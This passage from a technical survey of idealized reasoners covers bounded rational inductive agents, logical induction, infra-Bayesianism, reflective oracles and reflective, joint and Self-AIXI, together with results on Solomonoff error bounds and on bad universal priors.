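In round 2, A pays its entire allowance from round 1 and gets nothing back. In round 4, S pays 0.46 for a reward of 0.5. From then on, S can always afford its full bid and breaks even whenever it wins. A has to save more than 0.5 before it can win again, and its allowance keeps shrinking, so its next wins come in rounds 13, 22 and 36. After a thousand rounds, A has won only 14 times, its record is −14, and the agent's average overestimate is about 0.007 per round.

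The general proof uses the same accounting. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the agent's total overestimate is at most the total allowance paid out, and the average allowance per round approaches zero. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid must be short of money. Since its own allowance adds up to infinity, it can stay short only by losing an unlimited amount in tests. In LIA, by contrast, Budgeter permanently stops a trader that has used up its allowance.

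The auction doesn't require a search for a fixed point, and it takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses do. Some extra time is unavoidable, because a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice could recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. So no BRIA can be as fast as its own hypotheses if, in infinitely many rounds, it has at least two options and estimates a reward below 1.

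### What the agent earns

The theorems on reward generalize the examples above. If an efficient program can identify in each round an option that is sure to give a reward $L_t$, then in the long run a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against Dutch books, since an agent that could guarantee itself some amount will on average get at least that much.

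A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs are random with known averages, or merely look random to any method with as much computing power as the agent. The agent must be unable to predict the payoffs because it decides when to run its tests, and might otherwise test a hypothesis only in rounds with low payoffs.

If a predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable, taking one box guarantees a high reward, so a BRIA learns to take one box. Demski expects agents built on logical inductors to do the same if the predictor knows their action exactly, so this case does not distinguish the two approaches.

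It does distinguish a BRIA from an agent that minimizes *regret*, the gap between the reward it got and the reward the best option would have given. In one version of the problem, the first option is worth 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second is always worth p/4 more. Always taking the first option gives a reward of 0.75 but a regret of 0.25, because the second would have given 1. Always taking the second gives a reward of 0.25 and no regret. Minimizing regret would therefore mean giving up two thirds of the reward to avoid doing worse than an option the agent did not take.

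### Games between such agents

When two BRIAs play a game against each other repeatedly, each earns in the long run at least its *maximin* value, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin values, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

Dividing the payoffs by three in the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of LIEDT makes them fit between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1/3. If two agents cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate 0.5, those rounds alone contribute 0.6 to each agent's average reward, so neither overestimates. They use the remaining rounds for tests, in which one player takes some action and the other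 defects, which is the worst reply for the first player. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1 gets only 1/3 in each test, so its record falls without limit and the agent may reject it.

Both agents are therefore BRIAs, and they mostly cooperate even though each aims only at its reward in the current round. LIEDT learned to defect in this game because its opponent could not predict its exploration, whereas these two agents coordinate their tests. The theorem shows that such a pair exists, but it does not guarantee that two BRIAs built separately would cooperate, and it also allows pairs that almost always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to the equilibria that game theorists usually study.

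### What the criterion leaves out

A BRIA needs no formal language, list of theorems or prices. It does not have to compute digits of π that no decision depends on, which answers part of the complaint that logical induction demands too much. But if the options include bets on digits that a hypothesis can compute, the BRIA must learn to win those bets.

In exchange, a BRIA gives no probability for most claims. In each round it states only the reward it expects. Bets can reveal something like a probability, as with the digits of π, but only for claims that are settled in time to pay a reward in the same round. Nobody could offer it such a bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. A logical inductor assigns a probability to the conjecture every day, and also to undecidable sentences, on which bets will never pay out. A BRIA therefore can't replace a logical inductor for a mathematician who wants to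 know how likely a conjecture is.

The criterion also does not relate the agent's attitudes to one another the way affine coherence relates prices. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could imply such coherence, and they conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with some randomization. The focus on the current round is another disadvantage compared with AIXI, which will accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

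### Whether testing solves the problem of untaken actions

Testing solves the five-and-ten problem. If the bills count as rewards of 0.5 and 1, an agent that kept taking the 5 could not estimate much more than 0.5 on average, so a hypothesis that predicted 1 for taking the 10 would keep exceeding the agent's estimate. The agent would have to test that hypothesis and find that the reward fell short, but every test would yield the full 1. Unlike LIEDT, a BRIA cannot keep a bad estimate of an option by never choosing it.

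The auction also has no separate exploration mode. Every choice tests the hypothesis that won the round. The auction therefore avoids one of the objections to forced exploration, which is that the agent learns from one kind of action and applies the lesson to another.

But the tests need not be representative. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent tests defection only when the other player is also defecting. It never observes what it would earn by defecting against a cooperator, yet it can still satisfy the criterion. The question about untaken actions therefore remains, because the tests may not show whether a hypothesis's promise would have held in the rounds when the agent ignored it. Using promises avoids this problem when they hold in every round, but not when other agents behave differently during tests.

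Testing can also be fatal. If a hypothesis keeps promising the maximum reward for pressing a button that destroys the world, its allowance will eventually let it win an auction. The theory cannot represent this loss because it assumes that another round always follows. Agents that follow it also learn to maximize the current reward, so they have no reason to accept 5 dollars instead of 10 in Garrabrant's version of counterfactual mugging. Moving the standard from beliefs to choices removes the error that no experience could correct, but only for decisions that an agent can safely repeat under similar conditions.

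### Actions as beliefs that come true

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay mainly about language models, instead keeps the standard for beliefs and treats actions as a special kind of belief. Garrabrant, in *What would I do?*, had already described algorithms that use a logical inductor's predictions of their own output. The 2026 essay goes further and drops the separate rule for choosing. It describes a predictor connected to a device that acts on the world, and defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it sets the arm in motion.

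On this basis, a goal is something that the predictor considers likely and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it does not depend on the predictor's actions, and "I will freeze" is not one because the predictor considers it unlikely.

A logical inductor could learn through introspection which of its beliefs have this effect. More than one belief would be accurate, as with the sentence that is true exactly when its price is above 50 cents, and accuracy alone does not favour the better outcome. An inductor that is sure it will take the 5-dollar bill, and therefore takes it, has predicted perfectly. The proposal's author accepts this and would say that such an agent prefers the 5. That removes the five-and-ten problem, but only by giving up the idea that the agent wanted money and chose badly.

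The author has other reservations. "I will be hydrated" is also self-fulfilling, but it is a consequence of an action, not an action itself. To fix this, the author suggests counting as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that carries all the predictor's influence on the device. Long-term goals do not fit the definition either, since a future Olympic champion may at first think a medal unlikely. There is also no full mathematical model yet. If choosing means being uncertain about what one will come to believe, an inductor has less and less of a choice as its prices settle. The author also thinks logical inductors are so demanding that they are hard even to approximate.

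### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which dates from 2020, starts from decisions and changes what counts as a hypothesis. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Pathak explain that a hypothesis gives each action a *credal set*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick any distribution in the set. An action is worth its expected reward in the worst case. If all the agent knows is that a bet pays a dollar with a probability between 40% and 70%, the bet is worth 40 cents, and a sure 50 cents is better. The agent has to learn which hypothesis is true and earn nearly as much as the best action's worst-case value under that hypothesis. This suits an agent too small to model its whole world, because a hypothesis can leave most of the world unspecified. *Regret Bounds for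 Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that recommend one action, set a minimum for its expected result and allow anything to happen after the other actions, much like the promises that a BRIA tests. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for one special case, whose total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, but they prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so an efficient method for those very probably does not exist. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, infra-Bayesian learning settles on the single most useful partial hypothesis, whereas a logical inductor learns every pattern that applies.

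## The view that AIXI can be repaired in its own terms

Some researchers would keep AIXI's prior and its way of choosing actions, and change only the worlds it can consider. They think AIXI's main fault is either its dualism or the fact that no world in its mixture could contain an agent as powerful as AIXI. Neither fault has much to do with arithmetic, since an agent can predict its percepts, and even its own actions, without assigning a probability to Goldbach's conjecture. On this view, repairing AIXI does not require logical induction's market in mathematical sentences.

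### The anvil

Critics of AIXI argue that it could not foresee its own destruction, however much it knew about the cause. They imagine AIXI installed in a robot, on a computer with unlimited processing power, and rewarded for doing experiments. The robot drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen.

AIXI evaluates dropping the anvil like any other action, by predicting the percepts and rewards that would follow. A program needs extra bits to stop the percepts when the anvil lands, and nothing in AIXI's experience favours such a program over simpler ones in which the percepts continue. AIXI also has more computing power than any environment it considers, so none of those environments contains a machine that makes AIXI's choices. AIXI could learn that there is a computer behind its camera and that anvils crush computers, but it would still have no hypothesis in which its own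 thinking happens inside that computer.

Making the agent computable does not close this gap. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, but it needs about $t \times 2^l$ steps per decision itself. If l is 1,000, that is more than $10^{300}$ times the limit of t steps, so AIXItl is far too slow to be one of the programs it considers.

One specialist in AIXI replied that the critics confuse Solomonoff induction with AIXI, because they cite guarantees about sequence prediction when their complaint is about an agent's behavior. To behave sensibly near an anvil, AIXI only has to learn how its percepts and rewards depend on its actions, which does not require a model of its own algorithm. For such an agent, death is no different from seeing black forever and receiving some fixed reward, perhaps the lowest possible, and AIXI's mixture includes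 environments where this happens. An AIXI that has not yet learned that anvils are dangerous is like a child who has not learned it, and people could teach it in a similar way, by giving it very low rewards whenever it tried something risky.

The specialist handled damage to the robot in the same way. Suppose that after step 718, a fault makes the left-arm command move the right arm. A world with this fault is just another computable environment. AIXI will believe it sent the left-arm command, see the right arm move, and adjust.

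The reply shows that AIXI need not drop the anvil, but not that it will learn to avoid the anvil in time. As the specialist pointed out, no learner is guaranteed to do that. The reply is less convincing about the gap in power because it covers only computable changes to the robot and its surroundings. A world that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so AIXI's predictions there need not converge to the right ones.

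### A machine that does the opposite of what it is told

The same difficulty arises for any two programs that try to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. The two predictions also could not both be right, because whichever player was going to lose would switch. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs does not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the device.

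Their solution is an oracle O that answers questions about machines that can consult O. A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p. The oracle replies 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it is *reflective* if

$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0$$

where $T^O$ is the machine running with access to O. If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random. It has the same freedom in some cases where the machine might never produce an output.

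Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, so it has to answer at random. If it says yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above one half, 1 − q is below one half, so the oracle should always have said no. If q is below one half, it should always have said yes. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

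Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for every machine at once. Their proof uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and does not show how to find the oracle.

### An AIXI that belongs to its own hypothesis class

Reflective AIXI uses this oracle to widen AIXI's set of environments to every environment that a randomized machine with access to the oracle can generate, including all the computable ones. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that the weighted mixture of these environments is itself in the set, and that a machine with the same oracle can act optimally with respect to the mixture.

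To choose between two actions α and β, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

where V is the expected reward from each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, this probability is 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, hears yes, and takes α. If the two actions have the same value, the probability is exactly one half. The oracle may then give either answer, and either action is optimal. Exact ties were one of the features that put the original AIXI above the limit-computable level. The reflective agent never has to recognise a tie.

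Randomizing at ties also blocks the earlier proof that AIXI is more powerful than all its environments. That proof used an environment that runs a copy of the agent and gives reward only after the agent acts differently from the copy. An environment with the oracle can run this copy, but the copy makes its own calls to the oracle. At a tie, the copy and the agent may get different answers, so the agent can act differently from the copy and receive reward.

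Each agent's mixture now includes a world containing other reflective AIXIs. Game theorists call this property a *grain of truth*: each player's prior gives some probability to what the others actually do. Before this work, they could guarantee it only for small sets of strategies. One such set, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. But if the set also includes the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is sometimes outside it.

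A bad prior can still mislead an agent whose hypothesis class includes the agent itself. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could do much better, but its prior makes it nearly certain that playing tails even once would bring zero reward forever, so it never tries. The agents can avoid this trap by *Thompson sampling*, in which each agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that they play close to a best response to one another approaches 1 over time. But an agent that explores this way may also act on a hypothesis in which anvils are harmless.

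The oracle takes reflective AIXI further from the critics' picture of death in one respect. When a machine might stop producing percepts, the oracle assigns the missing probability to percepts of some kind. Percepts therefore never end in any of the agent's environments, and the agent must represent death as an endless run of uninformative percepts, as the specialist suggested.

### Approaching the oracle by trial and error

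The oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program numbers all queries and builds a table of tentative answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries and gives each a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The program runs each machine in those queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether any machine's output contradicts its entry. If the table passes, the program extends it to the next query and makes the entries more precise. If no extension passes, the program goes back and changes an earlier choice.

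Each stage has only finitely many tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of tables passes at every stage. The program therefore returns to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

A reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to work out the limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine, to within a third, without asking for the answer. The machine could then do the opposite without any randomness, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and either answer would be wrong.

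### Treating actions as more data

A simpler repair would leave the prior as it was and have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that researchers had generally assumed this would fail without proving it. They call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. It applies the universal semimeasure M to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so its probability for the next percept is

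$$\frac{M(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t)}{M(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI weights hypotheses by how well they predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI uses only percepts. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about which world it is in, so joint AIXI follows a kind of evidential decision theory.

Joint AIXI is still more powerful than the hypotheses in its mixture, so it is not guaranteed to predict its own actions well. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They test the simplest environment they can, which returns each action as the reward, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0.

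Ordinary AIXI can make only limited prediction errors here. Its mixture gives the copying environment a fixed weight w, and that environment predicts every percept perfectly, so the mixture's probability for the whole series of percepts never falls below w. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the series shrinks to zero. Its probability for the next percept keeps falling noticeably short of 1, even though each percept repeats the action before it. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. No program can compute such a sequence of actions, since M would learn the copying rule from any computable one.

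The positive result uses a small change to M called *normalization*, which divides M's probabilities for the possible next symbols by their sum so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1.

Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's lasting error in the copying environment is to assign too much probability to the percepts stopping, rather than to the wrong percept, because normalization is enough to fix its predictions. Suppose M gives 60% to the correct percept and 1% to the wrong one, and the other 39% belongs to programs that print the action and then nothing more. Normalization divides by 61%, which raises the probability of the correct percept to about 98%.

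Normalization may not be enough if the environment is random. The theorem does not cover an environment that copies the action 90% of the time, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to such cases, though they leave the question open. They also mention another mixture, in which hypotheses gain weight only by predicting percepts, though they may have been built to predict actions too. This mixture gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture gives it, so the copying environment cannot make it fail in this way.

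Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave, because it might never choose the actions that cause the trouble. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI vindicates Hutter's original decision to treat actions as separate inputs. They consider reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach, since its history comes from a process within its hypothesis class and there is no reason to treat its own actions as adversarial. Its one serious limitation, in their view, is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

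### Agents that predict what they will do

AIXI plans by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its later choices from its past behaviour. It has a mixture ζ of possible policies and a mixture ξ of environments. It uses ζ to predict its later actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that prediction.

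Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 if the agent follows it up correctly and 0 otherwise, while another gives 7 for certain. AIXI takes the first. A Self-AIXI that gives itself a 60% chance of following up correctly values the first at 6 and takes the second. As it learns more about itself, its predictions should improve, and the original paper argued that its behaviour would approach AIXI's.

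That argument assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was among those in ζ, without giving a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct such a set. If ζ includes every policy that a machine with the oracle can follow, it includes Self-AIXI's. The convergence argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent behaves after histories that its own policy would not produce, and nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets it.

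Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it cannot use its own choices as evidence about how other agents will act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent, and they predict actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among those the agents consider.

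Under a simplicity prior, such an agent expects other agents to resemble it. If its program takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding an unrelated agent of the same size to the description of the universe takes about 1,000 more bits, while adding a copy takes only a few. When the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, its decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. It can therefore cooperate, since mutual cooperation gives a higher reward than mutual defection.

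The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built would defect in the same game. They also model each other correctly, using the same kind of oracle, but they evaluate an action causally, by changing their own output while holding the other player's program fixed. Putting an agent in its own hypothesis class therefore does not determine how it should reason about actions it might not take, and the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory still applies to the repaired AIXI.

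The oracle also helps coordinate the players. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. For example, when two drivers must each choose a side of the road, one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could collide while each was certain of what the other would do. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that all players share an oracle is hard to justify. They find it more reasonable when an agent is only predicting itself, and suggest that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

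Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 work on space-time embedded intelligence went furthest in giving up dualism. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and an anvil could overwrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

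### Fixed points without a deadline

Fallenstein and colleagues used their oracle to study agents that are part of their environment but still reason perfectly. They wanted to find out which difficulties of real agents come from limited computation and which come from the lack of a clean boundary with the world. They did not expect the oracle to solve the problem of limited computing power. *Embedded Agency* uses "embedded" more strictly, for agents that are smaller than their world and must therefore reason with limited resources. By that standard, reflective AIXI is only partly embedded.

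Like LIA's prices, a reflective oracle is a fixed point. When a machine does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the oracle answers "yes" half the time, much as the price of an inductor's paradoxical sentence ends up near 50 cents. But MarketMaker sets only finitely many prices each day, while the oracle must answer infinitely many queries at once.

Reflective AIXI is still logically omniscient about any computation that finishes. To learn whether the digit of π at position $10^{100}$ is a 7, it can query the oracle about a machine that computes the digit and outputs 1 if it is a 7 and 0 otherwise. The oracle must give the right answer, and does so in a single step.

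Reflective AIXI has less information about computations that never finish. Suppose a machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. If a counterexample exists, the oracle must answer "yes" when asked whether the machine outputs 1. If none exists, the machine never outputs anything and the oracle can give any answer, so a "yes" does not prove that there is a counterexample. This is a kind of ignorance, but the oracle's answer does not represent a reasonable degree of belief in the conjecture.

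The program that approaches the oracle changes its answers as it computes for longer, but the theory sets no standard for how those answers should reflect logical uncertainty in the meantime. At stage k, the only test is whether some machine has contradicted the table within k steps. Until the machines that compute the distant digit of π have finished, the table can list both 7 and 3 as certain values of the digit and still pass. The program will eventually correct at least one of these entries. The logical induction criterion was designed to cover the period before that correction.

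## The dispute over guarantees that hold only in the limit

The logical induction criterion concerns what a reasoner should believe while it waits for proofs, but it sets no time by which those beliefs must be accurate. Solomonoff induction has a bound on its total error, and anyone who can describe a data source can calculate this bound for it. Critics of Solomonoff induction reply that nobody can run the predictor that meets the bound.

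### An error bound for a predictor that nobody can run

Suppose that a computable source μ produces bits one at a time. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the earlier bits, and let $M_t$ be the probability that M assigns. Solomonoff's 1978 result gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

If the shortest program for the source is 100 bits long, the right-hand side is about 35. This is because μ is one of the predictors in M's mixture, so M's expected total loss exceeds μ's by at most 100 bits. A prediction that is off by d adds at least about 2.9d² bits to the expected loss, so 100 bits allow a total squared error of at most about 35.

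An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so on average M makes at most about 3,500 errors of that size or larger, however long the sequence. The bound does not restrict when these errors happen, and some could follow a million accurate predictions.

*On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* describes this rapid convergence as Solomonoff's central result, but M is not computable. Suppose that after a day of computing, a program has established that M(x) is at least 0.010 and M(x1) is at least 0.006. Dividing the second bound by the first would give the next bit a 60% chance of being a 1. Another day might raise the first bound to 0.020 and leave the second unchanged, which would halve the prediction to 30%. The program cannot determine at any stage how far its bounds are from the true values.

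No computable predictor can match the bound for every computable source. For any such predictor, there is a source that outputs 1 when the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. This source is computable because the predictor is. The predictor's squared error is at least 0.25 on every bit, so the total reaches 35 by the 140th bit and keeps growing.

The same source also defeats a logical inductor's daily prices, because they are computable. The source is a version of the paradoxical sentence that is true when its price is below 50 cents, except that the inductor observes the answer instead of waiting for a proof. The inductor's price for the next bit converges to 50 cents, which leaves no pattern for an efficient trader to exploit, but its total squared error is infinite.

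Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders answer that different priors converge as data accumulate. Defenders also answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But those approximations do not always converge with one another, so anyone who relies on them can no longer say that the choice of machine stops mattering.

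### Any finite number of bad days

A computer can run LIA, but the criterion it meets is very permissive about the short run. A logical inductor whose prices are changed on finitely many days is still a logical inductor, by a theorem called *closure under finite perturbations*. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. The proof turns a trader that exploits the altered market into one that exploits the original, by building the altered prices into the trader's formulas. The two traders' profits differ only on the altered days, so the total difference is finite.

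The same theorem applies to the first million days, or the first $10^{100}$. A finite record of prices therefore cannot show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. One can prove that an algorithm satisfies it, as Garrabrant and colleagues do for LIA, but one cannot use the criterion to grade a reasoner's performance so far.

The cap on what each trader can win from LIA limits some mistakes. For the tenth trader with an allowance of 1 dollar, the cap is 6,144 dollars. Suppose this trader repeatedly buys one share of a theorem for 95 cents or less and waits for the proof before buying again. It gains at least 5 cents each time, so it can complete fewer than 122,880 such bets.

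This limits the mistakes that the trader bets on, but LIA can make many more while the trader waits. For example, the deductive process confirms the nth output of the slow program prg on day $10^{n-1}$. If a trader buys the tenth statement on day 10, its money is tied up until day one billion, and LIA could misprice every statement in between. The trader's next purchase would pay out on a day whose number has a billion digits. The trader could make many smaller purchases instead, but it would earn less on each. The limit on winnings also doubles with each place down the list of traders, whereas Solomonoff's bound rises by only about 0.35 with each bit of the source's program.

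### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time for LIA. The running time depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries rational prices, and their definitions do not specify either order. If the traders mention ten sentences and MarketMaker tries prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, it may have to consider about $10^{30}$ price lists for a single day.

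"Logical Induction" describes an expected trade-off between the time an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to approach their limits, but leaves the details as an open problem. The paper does prove that, for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs, no program can take any theorem φ and any ε > 0 and compute a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε.

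If a program could compute f, another program could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- It looks for a proof of φ.
- It looks for a number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof eventually succeeds and the search through prices never does. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps φ's limiting price below 1, so the search through prices eventually succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory.

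This argument applies to logical induction and to any other computable reasoner whose probabilities converge to 1 for theorems and to something lower for everything else. No algorithm with those two properties can have a general deadline.

Mercier and colleagues consider this lack of deadlines fatal. While a computer is approaching a limit-computable probability, nobody knows how close its current answer is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They argue that such a probability is as useless to finite beings as one that has no definition in arithmetic. The objection applies to both M's predictions of the next bit and an inductor's limiting prices, and it implies that Leike and Hutter's minimum requirement for an ideal is too weak.

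Mercier and colleagues think Keynes's quip that "in the long run, we are all dead" dismisses long-run guarantees too quickly, because statisticians rely on long-run results all the time. But statisticians know how fast those results take hold. For example, a random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and quadrupling the sample halves the margin.

The complaint is strongest against using an inductor's limiting prices, which are what the reasoner would believe after thinking forever, to outperform M. It is weaker against the daily prices, which a computer can calculate exactly. Provability induction is a guarantee about the daily prices, but it does not specify the day on which it starts to hold.

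### What a rate looks like in a simpler theory

The bounded agents of Oesterheld and colleagues meet a different long-run criterion. But their auction makes it possible to calculate how fast they meet one part of it, because the allowance given to hypotheses limits how much an agent can overestimate its rewards. That allowance can shrink at different speeds, as long as its average per round approaches zero and the total given to each hypothesis grows without bound.

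| Allowance of hypothesis i in round n | Limit on average overestimate after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until hypothesis 10 has received 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(n\,i^2)$ | 0.012 | about $3\times10^{21}$ |
| $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ | 0.10 | about 660 |

Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list recommends an option that always gives a reward of 1, while a reliable rival bids 0.5 every round. The tenth hypothesis cannot win until it has accumulated more than 0.5. Under the first schedule, the agent makes accurate estimates early but may take impractically long to test this hypothesis. Under the second, it tests the hypothesis within about 700 rounds but can overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime. Both schedules satisfy the criterion, although the difference would matter a great deal to a real agent.

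Weaker versions of logical induction have not produced comparable figures. A 2026 suggestion is to protect the market only against traders with short programs, so that an inductor need not learn every pattern that some efficient program can generate, but its author had not found a principled way to do this. Giving less weight to complicated traders is not enough, because unlimited winnings stay unlimited when multiplied by a tiny weight.

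### The universal machine and the order of traders

Each ideal contains an arbitrary choice. Solomonoff's prior depends on the universal machine, which determines which programs are short, and LIA's early prices depend on the order in which it lists traders. A bad choice can make either one very inaccurate at first. Someone could design a universal machine on which every useful program is more than a million bits long, and Solomonoff's bound would allow a million errors.

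In both theories, the harm that an arbitrary choice can do to prediction is provably limited. Changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program, and therefore the bound on M's errors, by at most a constant. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about their Occam bounds. LIA meets the criterion whatever the order of its traders, although the order can permanently affect the price of an undecidable sentence, because the traders who backed one side never lose money through a proof.

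For an agent, the damage can be permanent. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, using a *dogmatic prior*. The prior is built from any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing. It gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that produces the same percepts as AIXI's usual mixture while the agent behaves this way, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. The usual mixture gets a weight of ε/2.

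If ε is 0.01, AIXI initially assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the policy will end all reward. Following the policy never changes that probability, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows it. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward from departing is less than 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

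The prior is still universal, since it gives positive weight to every environment in the class. Another, the *indifference prior*, makes every action look equally good to an AIXI with a limited lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

These results also undermine the measure of intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, which has AIXI as its upper bound. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score almost as low as possible when a different machine supplies the weights for the environments. If the weights come from a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

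AIXI had another claim to optimality that did not depend on the machine. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every agent is. If two agents differ, there is a point where they first act differently. Some computable environment leads to that point, then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first one does and reward 0 forever to any other. The second agent therefore cannot be at least as good everywhere. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal mixture is Pareto optimal as a predictor, but this is a weak distinction for predictors too. A predictor that always assigns 50% is also Pareto optimal, because nothing predicts fair coin tosses better.

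### How each side replies

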